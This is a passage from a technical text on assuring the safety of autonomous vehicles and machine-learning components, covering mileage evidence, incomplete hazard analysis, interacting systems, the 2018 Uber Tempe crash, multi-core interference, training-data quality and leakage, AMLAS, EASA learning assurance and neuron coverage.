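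The required mileage also depends on which deaths count. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo vehicle, and one person died. If every death in a crash involving a robotaxi counts, one death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 578 million. Excluding crashes that other drivers caused would lower the requirement, but the human baseline would then have to exclude them too.

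### Whether a software change erases the record

Alexander and colleagues called accumulated mileage an invalid solution in 2018. They argued that mileage evidence is unstructured and can't be divided up or connected to particular parts of the design, so any change to the system invalidates all of it. They added that most miles are uneventful, whereas assessors care about emergencies.

How much a software change matters depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks. It could drive the million miles in Bishop's crash comparison in about half a week, so it could repeat that comparison for every release. The 275 million miles needed to support a claim about deaths would take more than two and a half years and span about 23 releases, so no single release would have enough miles to support that claim.

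The developer could add up the miles from all releases. The total would be good evidence of how the fleet has performed on average, and some evidence that the developer's update process works. The developer could infer less from it about the release now on the road. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that only a long run without trouble can restore confidence. In this fleet, an update that made the cars ten times as deadly as human drivers would still have more than one chance in four of completing its six weeks without a death.

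The 2018 verdict was therefore right about deaths but too sweeping about common crashes. The complaint about structure is also weaker now, because Kusano and colleagues divided Waymo's record by type of crash. Their breakdown shows which situations the cars handle well, but not which part of the software is responsible, so an assessor cannot use it to determine which results would still hold after a change to that part.

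### What autonomy adds

The problem is unsolved in general, and autonomy makes it worse. Even if conventional code replaced every neural network in the shuttle, nobody could test that code for three billion hours.

City streets present a far wider range of conditions than an aircraft's flight envelope. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is specific to the environment it runs in, and that there is no method for converting a figure from one environment to another. When a robotaxi service opens in a snowier city, its earlier miles may be weak evidence of how it will perform there, because a neural network can behave differently when conditions change (distribution shift).

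Rare situations matter more for the same reason. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in five million miles, and the car fails to stop half the time. The invented fleet would meet this situation two or three times during each release, too seldom to measure how often the car fails. Many street situations are this rare, and together they may account for much of the remaining danger. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, suggest starting under narrow conditions and relaxing them in stages, and injecting faults to make rare events happen more often in tests. Both methods give developers more information per mile, but neither produces a failure rate for open streets.

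Frequent updates are partly a business choice, because a developer could release software as rarely as an aircraft maker does. But when a car mishandles a new situation, the developer needs to correct the software soon. How an assessor should approve each correction is a separate problem.

No one can test either the elevator computer or a neural network for enough hours to show the reliability that passengers need. The largest difference between them is in what other evidence is available. For the elevator computer, development assurance provides it, but much of that work depends on written requirements and readable code. A neural network lacks these, so its assessor has to rely much more heavily on testing.

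## Incomplete hazard lists, interacting systems and human supervisors

Hazard analysis, like importance sampling, misses any danger that nobody has thought of. Replacing every neural network in the shuttle with conventional code would not fix this. It also would not make the shuttle safe around other manufacturers' vehicles, keep its human supervisor alert, or reveal everything its processor might do.

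### Why nobody can show that a hazard list is complete

Engineers look for hazards in a description of the system, such as a parts list or a diagram of who controls what. They can check that they have considered everything in the description, but not that it contains everything that matters, because there is no complete list of real dangers to compare it with. If a hazard is missing, nobody writes a requirement or a test for it, and the records that trace requirements to tests still look complete.

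In January 2008 a British Airways Boeing 777 arriving at Heathrow from Beijing lost thrust in both engines and came down short of the runway. Everyone on board survived. Ice had collected in the fuel system during the flight, broken loose on the approach and restricted the flow of fuel to both engines, so having a second engine did not help. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the certification requirements did not account for this risk because nobody had recognised it.

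Engineers can try to estimate how many hazards they have missed with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams analyse the shuttle separately. The first finds 40 hazards, the second finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The first team therefore found 80% of the second team's hazards. If it also found 80% of all hazards, there are 50 in total. The two teams found 46 between them, so they missed about four. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same hazards. Teams with similar training probably will, just as Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes.

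ISO 21448, a car industry standard published in 2022, aims to reduce the number of unknown hazards. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, which means safety from hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a shuttle's camera may work perfectly and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. In the standard's terms, the low sun is a triggering condition.

The standard sorts driving situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle behaves dangerously in them. Developers start with the known dangerous situations. For the low sun, they might add a laser scanner or stop the service at sunset, and then test the change. Next they look for unknown dangerous situations by driving long distances, varying conditions at random in a simulator and monitoring vehicles in service. They can treat any they find in the same way. They release the vehicle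 when they judge that the remaining risk from known and unknown situations is acceptably low.

The risk from unknown situations is the difficult part to judge. An estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for wartime codebreaking can help. If a fleet has driven for 10,000 hours and met 20 kinds of dangerous situation exactly once each, its developers should expect a new kind about once every 10,000 ÷ 20 = 500 hours. The estimate assumes that future driving will resemble past driving and that somebody recognises each dangerous situation. It doesn't indicate how serious the next new kind will be. Showing that new kinds are extremely rare would take the same impractical amount of driving as showing a very low failure rate.

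Experts at the 2024 seminar reported by Troubitsyna and colleagues called the standard "notoriously ambiguous" for assessing machine learning. They also criticised the industry for specifying operational design domains poorly and inconsistently. A vague domain makes it harder to judge the search for unknown situations, because nobody can tell which situations the search should cover.

Autonomy makes gaps in the hazard list more dangerous. A bus driver who finds a mattress in the road will steer round it, even though no engineer wrote a requirement about mattresses. Haugh and colleagues note that testers have traditionally relied on operators' common sense for many kinds of safety. They add that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete because they are based on an analogy with human behaviour. One of the groups in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of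 Robotics* made a similar point about railway inspection robots, which must cope with trespassers. Human-operated systems often handle trespassers better. Alexander and colleagues expect unforeseen threats to be more common with new technology than with established technology.

These are differences of degree, since engineers of conventional aircraft also miss hazards. Learned perception adds a separate difficulty because nobody can fully specify what the component should recognise. The best partial remedy is a safeguard that does not depend on the cause of the danger. A laser scanner that makes the shuttle brake for any solid object will protect it from the mattress, but won't help with a hole in the road if nobody has considered holes as a hazard.

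### Systems that are safe separately but not together

Some hazards are easy to miss because they exist only when several systems interact. In one case from currency trading, the pound fell by almost 9% against the dollar in about 40 seconds shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, then quickly recovered most of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements' *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017) reconstructs the event from trading records.

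At 00:07:03 a pound cost $1.26. Heavy selling pushed the price down to about $1.25 in eight seconds, but trading was still orderly. Several rules then made the fall worse.

- Banks that deal in currency options offset their risk by buying or selling the currency itself. As the pound fell, they had to sell more pounds, and some did so automatically.
- Investors had left stop-loss orders, which tell a dealer to sell when the price reaches a set level.
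- The Chicago futures exchange paused trading for ten seconds at 00:07:15, as its rules require after a very sharp move.
- Automated market-makers, the programs that continuously offer to buy and sell, quoted more cautious prices or stopped quoting. Some relied on Chicago for price information, and the pause made it harder for them to continue.

By 00:07:34 the price had reached $1.20, and several trading platforms had run out of offers to buy pounds. Seven seconds later, a trade went through at $1.1491.

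Each of these rules is sensible for the firm or exchange that uses it, but together they formed a loop in which a falling price caused more selling and drove away buyers, which lowered the price further. Options hedging and client orders could have led to about £3.5 billion of selling, while the two platforms that the Bank for International Settlements studied traded only a little over £2 billion in the ten minutes around the event.

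The investigators found no single cause. They could not rule out a mistyped order or deliberate manipulation, and they noted that the staff on duty at that hour had less experience of trading sterling. A later Bank of England study, summarised in Central Banking's *BoE paper scrutinises 2016 sterling flash crash*, found a great many trades, most of them small. Many participants reacting at once would be expected to produce this pattern, although one large order split into pieces could look similar. Sharp gaps in price also occurred in older markets where people traded by voice, so the problem can arise without learning or software.

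Alexander and colleagues fear that driverless cars from competing makers could cause something similar on the road. As an invented example, suppose every car brakes 10% harder than the car in front, to be safe. If the first car slows gently at 2 m/s², the tenth car behind it brakes at 5.2 m/s². The fourteenth would have to brake at 7.6 m/s², more than its tyres could deliver on a wet road. A test with only two cars would not reveal this problem.

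Human drivers also overreact and cause pile-ups, so autonomy changes this problem only in degree, though possibly by a great deal. Thousands of cars with the same software will react in the same way, and an update can alter all of them overnight. Drivers can also settle some conflicts with a wave, which is harder for a car with nobody in it.

In 2018 Alexander and colleagues considered having a central authority keep a detailed simulation of all the autonomous systems on the road. They noted that the authority would have to show that the simulation was realistic enough, choose how many runs to do, and keep up with software updates. If ten makers each have three software versions in use, there are 435 possible pairs of different versions and 4,060 possible groups of three. If each maker also releases an update every six weeks, a new version appears about every four days. The authority would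 also have to decide who must change when two makers' cars conflict. Making the newcomer change would reward whichever company reached the market first, even if its cars were worse.

A more practical remedy is to give every car rules that keep any combination of cars safe. For example, regulators could require a car to brake no harder than the car in front unless it is short of room. If cars kept enough distance to follow this rule, braking would not grow stronger along the line, whoever made them, and testers could check each model separately. But somebody has to foresee an interaction before writing a rule for it, and a safeguard can itself interact with other systems. The pause in Chicago was a safeguard, but other platforms kept trading, and the investigators concluded that the Chicago halts may have made the disruption worse.

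### People who supervise reliable machines

Many developers rely on a person to catch whatever the hazard analysis and the software miss. People do this badly when they rarely have to intervene. A 1948 study by Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps for two hours and had to report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. The double jumps came many times an hour, whereas the supervisor of a good automated car may wait days for an event that matters.

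Taking over from an automated system is also difficult. In a simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control of an automated car at 70 mph when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, in which a car at that speed travels about 60 to 800 metres. They generally took longer if they had been reading. Drivers usually respond faster to an urgent warning, but they may grab the wheel before they understand the situation.

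#### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own experimental driving system to the car, a Volvo, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's official investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes this sequence.

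| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
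| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The system misclassified the pedestrian and, each time the classification changed, discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew of this hazard. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her.

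Uber's safety management had removed much of the protection against a perception failure. The designers added the one-second delay in braking to avoid false alarms, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely, not to reduce the severity of the impact. It also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching the maximum of 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left when the system detected the emergency.

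The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brakes, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with the emergency brakes working. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, but separate tests by Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, also found that the standard car could avoid the crash or greatly reduce its speed.

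Supervision failed as well. Until the autumn before the crash, Uber had put two people in each car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The operator in Tempe had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Uber had a camera pointed at her, but managers seldom reviewed the recordings. In the previous year, they had caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and had dismissed half and retrained the rest. Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

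The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The investigators called long periods of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber could have expected them. Conventional driving software would have needed the same supervision, so only part of this accident concerns machine learning.

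When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time, kept Volvo's emergency braking system enabled and reduced the top speed from 45 to 25 mph. A German government ethics commission, quoted by Alexander and colleagues, went further in 2017 and said that the need for an abrupt handover should be "virtually obviated". Avoiding abrupt handovers is the better remedy, because attention monitoring can detect whether drivers are looking at the road, but not whether they understand what is happening. It requires a car that can reach a safe stop by itself, which is much harder on a busy street than on a fenced route.

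#### Supervisors in another place

Robotaxi companies have moved the supervisor out of the car. Remote staff usually send the car guidance when it requests help and do not steer it, so they don't have to react within a second. But they see only what its cameras send, and they may join after the problem has begun. The regulators in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* listed reduced awareness of the situation among the main challenges, and wanted evidence that operators can intervene effectively.

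One person often assists several cars. Suppose each of 20 cars needs help 3% of the time. If their needs are independent, two or more cars will need help at once about 12% of the time. But their needs are not always independent. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights, and Waymo said its cars sent so many requests for confirmation that some waited for an answer, which added to congestion. A company that staffs for the average number of requests can therefore run short of people when conditions are worst.

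Human attention is as limited in an airliner or a control room as in an autonomous car, so the supervision problem differs only in degree. Pilots in cruise, for example, usually have longer to respond than a driver in town. Remote supervision works only if the car detects that it needs help, and it won't request help if it mistakes a pedestrian for an empty lane.

### Processors that nobody can fully describe

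Even a correct program runs on a chip that its developers did not design. A multi-core processor has several processing units, called cores, that can run different programs at the same time. Because the cores share memory and other parts of the chip, one program can delay another even if the two never exchange data. Engineers call this interference.

Suppose the shuttle's brake program takes 2 milliseconds when it runs alone: 1 millisecond calculating and 1 millisecond on 10,000 memory requests of 100 nanoseconds each. If every request has to wait for one request from each of three programs on other cores, it takes 400 nanoseconds. The whole program then takes 5 milliseconds and misses a 4-millisecond deadline, even though its code has not changed. Testers may never see this worst case, because it depends on what the other programs are doing at the same instant.

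Ashmore and Sharp argue that no set of requirements can capture everything a processor does. A chip supports far more kinds of program than any one developer considers, and its behaviour depends on physical effects such as ageing and cosmic rays. Developers can control some unwanted behaviour by changing the chip's settings, but not if they expect something the chip can't do. For example, a developer used to single-core chips may assume that a program has a device to itself, or the manual may contain mistakes. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give slightly wrong answers to some divisions because a table built into the chip had missing entries.

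Aviation now has specific guidance on multi-core processors. An international group of certification specialists published a position paper, CAST-32A, in 2016. EASA replaced it with formal guidance, AMC 20-193, in 2022, and the FAA followed with an equivalent in 2024. Applicants have to identify how programs on different cores can interfere with each other, limit the effects, and show that each program still has enough time and memory. If they can show that the processor keeps the programs apart, they may test each program separately. Otherwise they have to test with all the software running together. They also have to plan how the aircraft will detect and handle processor failures, which may require a safeguard outside the chip.

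Applicants therefore have an accepted route for multi-core processors, which they lacked when Alexander and colleagues put new hardware among the hardest problems in 2018. The route still depends on finding every form of interference, just as hazard analysis depends on finding every hazard, and a chip maker may not publish enough detail for an applicant to be sure of having done so.

Autonomy makes the existing hardware problem worse. Large neural networks need more computing power than a simple processor can supply, so developers often run them on accelerators, chips that carry out many calculations at once. Alexander and colleagues note that some of these newer chips are much more complex than multi-core processors. A typical network performs nearly the same sequence of calculations on every image, which removes some of the variation in its running time but not the delays caused by sharing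 memory.

If the brake controller and the monitor run on a separate, simpler processor, the monitor can stop the shuttle when the perception chip's output is late, but this timing check will not catch wrong output that arrives on time.

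## Assuring behaviour that comes from data instead of requirements

The timing check can stop the shuttle when the perception network is late, but an assessor needs evidence about the network itself to argue that its answers are right. For the elevator computer, the equivalent evidence is a chain of records linking each hazard to a requirement, the requirement to code, and the code to a test. Training a network on data removes the link between requirement and code, because the network's behaviour comes from the data.

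### Examples in place of a specification

An engineer who tries to define "pedestrian" might start with an upright shape between one and two metres tall with two legs. This definition leaves out wheelchair users, crawling toddlers and anyone half hidden by a parked van, but includes shop-window dummies. Each correction creates new exceptions. "Tumour" is no easier to define, because radiologists learn to recognise tumours largely by looking at many scans and cannot turn everything they know into rules a programmer could code.

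Developers therefore use labelled training examples in place of a specification. According to SCSC (2022), these examples encode the requirements only implicitly, so neither stakeholders nor developers can review the requirements directly. For example, a reviewer who reads the requirement "reverse within half a second" can object that half a second is too long, but the same reviewer may look through 100,000 street photographs without noticing that none of them shows a person on crutches.

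People can still write requirements for the network as a whole, such as how often it may miss a pedestrian, but nobody can point to the weights that recognise crutches. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the same gap in aviation certification, where training produces a low-level design that nobody can trace directly to the aircraft's requirements.

### What the data have to be like

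If the data replace the specification, assessors have to examine the data as they would requirements. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) name four properties to check. Their example is a network that finds road signs for a driverless car in Britain. The last column of the table applies the same four properties to the medical-imaging device.

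| Property | Question | Road signs | Medical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the examples resemble what the system will meet? | Pictures taken in Germany show some signs that British roads do not have | The scans come from the approved types of scanner |
| Completeness | Do they cover the conditions that affect the answer? | Rain, fog, glare, darkness, damaged and half-hidden signs | Different ages and body sizes, early disease, blurred images |
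| Balance | Are there enough examples of each answer? | Rare signs appear as often as common ones | Enough of the patients are ill |
| Accuracy | Are the measurements and labels right? | Each marked box contains the whole sign, even if a branch hides part of it | The label matches the illness the patient turned out to have |

The amount of data needed for completeness grows quickly with the number of features. Paterson and colleagues list six features that affect the sign detector, three with four possible values and three with three. These make 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the developers have to collect examples of every one that can occur. Ten pictures of each would come to about 17,000 for a single kind of sign. The list leaves out snow, so a data set could cover every combination and still contain no snowy roads. Engineers can check the data only against the conditions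 that somebody thought of, as with a hazard list.

Balance matters because rare answers are often the important ones. If one patient in 100 needs treatment, a network that always answers *All-Clear* is right 99% of the time. Developers therefore add more scans of ill patients, but this changes what the test results mean. Suppose a network detects 90% of ill patients and wrongly sends 5% of healthy ones for treatment. In a test where half the patients are ill, about 95% of its *Treatment* answers are correct. In a clinic where one patient in 100 is ill, only about 15% are correct, because there are many more healthy people to misdiagnose. The hospital has to adjust for this difference before it uses the test to estimate harm.

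Wrong labels limit what a test can show. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. If 1% of the hospital's labels are wrong, a perfect network will seem to make ten mistakes in every 1,000 scans, so the test cannot show that a network makes fewer than one mistake per 1,000. Alexander and colleagues suggest using old records that contain both the original diagnosis and the eventual outcome, which would reveal patients who were wrongly given the all-clear. But they expect the right answer to be hard to establish for some of the most useful cases, such as images that the scanner corrupted.

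The people who label the data sometimes disagree about the right label. SCSC asks whether a person walking next to a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The woman whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe was pushing a bicycle, and the car's software kept changing its classification of her.

### Independent data for the final test

The network's final test has to use data that played no part in its development. Alexander and colleagues want a separate team to run the test on separate data, but say it is unclear how separate the data must be. Developers can easily get this wrong, as the imaging device shows.

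Suppose a hospital has five scans from each of 1,000 patients. The developers shuffle all 5,000 images, train the network on 80% of them and test it on the rest. No image appears in both sets, but only about one test image in 600 (0.2⁴) comes from a patient with no images in the training set. The network can therefore learn to recognise individual patients, perhaps by the shape of a rib or an old fracture, and repeat the diagnosis it saw in training. If it is right on 98% of scans from patients it was trained on and 80% of scans from new patients, the test score will be almost 98%. Keeping all of each patient's scans in the same set would have given a score of about 80%, which is the accuracy to expect when the device is used on new patients.

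Ekin Yagis and colleagues measured this effect on brain scans in *Effect of Data Leakage in Brain MRI Classification Using 2D Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). Each scan consists of many slices. In one experiment, they labelled the patients with random diagnoses, so there was nothing to learn and accuracy should have been 50%. The networks scored about 96% when slices from one person could appear in both the training and test sets, but 50% when the researchers separated the sets by person.

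Separating patients may still not be enough. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on these than on X-rays of new patients from the original hospitals. The networks could also tell with almost perfect accuracy which hospital system an image came from. Pneumonia was far more common in one of the hospitals, so identifying the source of an image helped predict the diagnosis, but only in the training data. An entirely independent data set protects against such shortcuts, as SCSC notes, though it can cost much more.

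The 3,000 failure-free scans the hospital needs to rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 should also be independent, so they should come from about 3,000 patients. Five scans of one person do not count as five separate tests.

Finally, the test data stop being independent once the developers have reacted to the results. Suppose they test 100 versions of a network on the same 1,000 images, and each version has a true accuracy of 90%. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the top-scoring one will get about 92% by chance. A team that chooses this version and reports its score has overstated the network's accuracy without breaking any obvious rule.

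### AMLAS, a method for building the safety case

Researchers at the University of York have organised these checks into a method called AMLAS, published in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). AMLAS covers components that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in use. Each of its six stages ends with a template for part of the safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence.

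Paterson and colleagues work through the stages for a network that finds stop signs in a car's video.

In stage 1, scope, engineers work out what the whole vehicle needs from the component. In the example, the network must detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, have false detections in fewer than 1% of frames, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres. If a conventional part offers the same protection, the requirement can be weaker. The argument assumes that the vehicle's hazard analysis is correct.

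These figures depend heavily on the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a network with a 1% error rate would falsely detect a stop sign about every three seconds. If the car braked only after five detections in a row, and the errors were independent, it would stop falsely about once in 90,000 hours. But the errors may not be independent, because an advertisement that looks like a stop sign may cause a false detection in every frame.

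**Stage 2: requirements for the network.** The developers translate these needs into quantities they can measure in training. Here the network must score at least 0.90, across the listed weather and lighting, on a standard measure that combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. Experts or simulations then check the translation, because an average can hide a dangerous pattern. For example, a network that detects nineteen of the twenty signs in every frame but always misses the same one has a 95% detection rate, yet the car will drive straight through the junction with the missed sign.

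**Stage 3 covers data.** The developers write requirements for the four properties in the table and collect three data sets: one for development, one for their own tests, and one for independent verification. In the example, they find too few pictures of heavy rain and add artificial ones. They then need a reason to believe that the artificial rain affects the network as real rain does.

In stage 4, the team trains many candidate networks, records the reasons for its choices, and uses its own test data to select one. The candidates differ in how they trade missed signs against false detections, so the team has to judge which error is more dangerous.

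**Stage 5: verification.** People independent of the developers test the chosen network on data the developers have not used. To find weaknesses, they include many difficult cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog and poor light. The raw score is therefore not the failure rate on ordinary roads. Mathematical proofs can add evidence about how the network responds to small changes in an image.

**Stage 6: deployment.** The team repeats the tests on the car's own computer and plans how to monitor the network in service. Monitoring can reveal gaps in the first stage. After an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer entered clinical use, its developers found a hazard that their analysis had missed, in which the system correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue.

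Researchers have also applied AMLAS to a wildfire alarm and to a system that recommends drug doses for sepsis. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents a complete, public safety case for a braking system, but the system ran only in a simulator and under narrow conditions. These projects show that teams can follow the method, but not that systems built with it have fewer accidents.

AMLAS also leaves difficult judgements to its users. Paterson and colleagues list as open questions how to define precise measures for safety requirements, how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds, and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid. A developer can complete every stage without knowing whether ten pictures per combination are enough.

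### Learning assurance in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a similar process called learning assurance. It replaces the part of development assurance that depends on readable code. The rest of the aircraft still goes through the usual safety assessment.

Applicants start by describing where and how they will use the system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) identifies three central descriptions. The concept of operations explains the system's purpose and users. The operational domain gives the operating conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain gives them for its learned part. Suppose an aid that helps pilots line up with a runway is meant to work day and night, but its network has learned only from daylight pictures. The operational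 domain then includes night but the operational design domain does not, so the designers must give the aid another source of guidance after dark.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and testing up the right. EASA draws learning assurance as a W because the applicant verifies the network twice. The applicant sets requirements for the data, collects and labels them, trains the network and checks the result. The applicant then converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer and checks it again there, because conversion can change its outputs. An independent check of the data and the training process follows. Finally, the applicant tests the component against its original requirements.

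The evidence must cover generalisation and robustness in particular. Generalisation means the network performs as well on new inputs from its intended domain as the tests suggest. Robustness means it copes with disturbed or unusual inputs. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) lists a research project on practical ways to assess generalisation, robustness, and whether the data are complete and representative. It calls these topics central to making AI assurance practicable.

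The 2024 edition of EASA's guidance covered systems that assist people or work with them under supervision. In June 2026 the agency proposed a third edition. According to EASA (2026), it adds further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and also covers systems whose human user may be remote or absent. The consultation closed on 12 August 2026.

### The standards in late 2026

Several other bodies have written documents for learned components or the systems that contain them.

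| Document | Subject | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 as a specification, a step below a full international standard | A safety process for AI parts, including their data, and an assurance argument |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control | Draft in August 2025, with publication planned for 2026 | Objectives for developing and verifying learned parts |
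| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, mainly vehicles | Third edition published in 2023 | A safety case that covers a long list of topics |
| Safety-Critical Systems Club objectives | Autonomous systems in any industry | Fourth version published in 2024 | Objectives for the learned part, its surroundings and the whole system |
| EASA's AI rules | AI in European aviation | Proposed | Trustworthiness requirements, including learning assurance |

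The aviation draft is the most cautious. SAE International and EUROCAE, the standards bodies responsible for it, limit the first issue to networks that learn from labelled examples before entering service. The failure of such a network may have at most major consequences, which is Level C on the aviation scale. This rules out the elevator computer, which is Level A. The first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, while a page from EUROCAE's AI working group, *WG-114*, had given the end of 2026 as the target.

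All these documents consist mainly of objectives, which state what a developer has to achieve. An assessor also needs an accepted means of meeting each objective, which is a specific method whose results the assessor will recognise. For Level A software, the objective is to test the code's decisions adequately and the accepted means is modified condition/decision coverage, so everyone involved can tell when the work is finished.

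The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) has an equivalent objective for learned components, which is to verify the algorithm with "an appropriate level of coverage". SCSC suggests some ways to do this, but explains that these examples only show that the objective is at least partly feasible. UL 4600 similarly leaves it to the developer to justify most measures and thresholds. This flexibility helps while the technology is changing, but two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same evidence is enough.

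European aviation law explicitly separates objectives from the means of meeting them. EASA's November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains the general specifications, while EASA's rulemaking plan makes the acceptable means of compliance a separate task. EASA also told the trade publisher Halldale that a second proposal will connect the general framework to existing aviation rules (*Navigating the Runway*).

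Regulators have approved many medical products that use machine learning. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) point out in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* that regulators did this under rules originally devised for conventional software. These approvals show that a maker can persuade a regulator to accept one product, often one whose output a clinician reviews, but they have not produced a general method that other assessors accept. The problem of assuring learned behaviour is therefore unsolved in general. It is specific to autonomy because it disappears if fixed rules or a qualified person takes over the learned component's task.

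### Neuron coverage

Researchers have tried to develop an equivalent of code coverage for assessing neural networks. A network is made up of small units called neurons, each of which produces a number for every input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose number exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. If the tests push 600 of a network's 1,000 neurons above the threshold, its neuron coverage is 60%. The other 400, like code that no test has run, might contain behaviour that nobody has examined.

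Kexin Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). They showed that ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code in each of their networks, while neuron coverage stayed below 34%. Neuron coverage is therefore harder to satisfy than code coverage, but to be useful as evidence it also has to distinguish tests that find faults from tests that do not.

Later experiments suggest that coverage is a poor measure of how well a neural network has been tested. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong et al., 2019) compared 100 networks using 25 measures and found that improving coverage did not make networks more robust. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that tests generated to increase coverage detected fewer defects, looked less natural and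 pushed the networks towards a narrower range of answers.

Neuron coverage fails as a counterpart to code coverage partly because a neuron, unlike a branch that a programmer wrote, usually has no single assigned purpose. The network's answer depends on the combined strength of many neurons, so activating a neuron once reveals little about what it contributes to other answers. SCSC considers combinations of neurons more promising than single ones, but does not treat any such measure as equivalent to code coverage. It also warns that chips built for neural networks may not give testers access to the values they need.

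Newer methods compare the tests with the data or with the network's uncertainty. One, called surprise adequacy, measures how much the network's internal response to a test differs from its responses to the training data. Another selects tests that differ as much as possible from each other. Zohreh Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2023) found that one measure of this diversity was much better than neuron coverage at indicating which test sets would reveal faults.

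Michael Weiss and Paolo Tonella (2022) trained 32,200 networks to compare ways of deciding which tests to examine first. The simple method of starting with the inputs the network was least certain about worked better than methods using neuron coverage or surprise. It helps developers find mistakes with little effort, but it misses those the network makes with confidence, and an assessor can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

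### Coverage of situations

Testers can instead measure situation coverage, which is how many kinds of situation they have tried, described by conditions that people understand, such as fog or a half-hidden sign. For the stop-sign network, the listed conditions give up to 1,728 combinations. A smaller target is to include every pair of values, such as heavy rain with strong glare. A few dozen well-chosen pictures can include all 183 pairs.

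Covering only pairs of values assumes that two conditions are usually enough to cause a failure. If the network fails only when rain, glare and a damaged sign occur together, pictures chosen to cover every pair may miss the failure. Covering every group of three values means covering 847 groups. Succeeding on one picture of each group also doesn't show how often the network will succeed.

Testers can also look for gaps in the data. Alexander and colleagues mention a method that searches for the largest region without any examples. For example, if developers plotted their pictures by brightness and distance, they might find a large empty area for distant signs at dusk. SCSC recommends testing the opposite of a requirement too. For a pedestrian detector, this means including pictures that definitely contain no pedestrian and ones where it is unclear.

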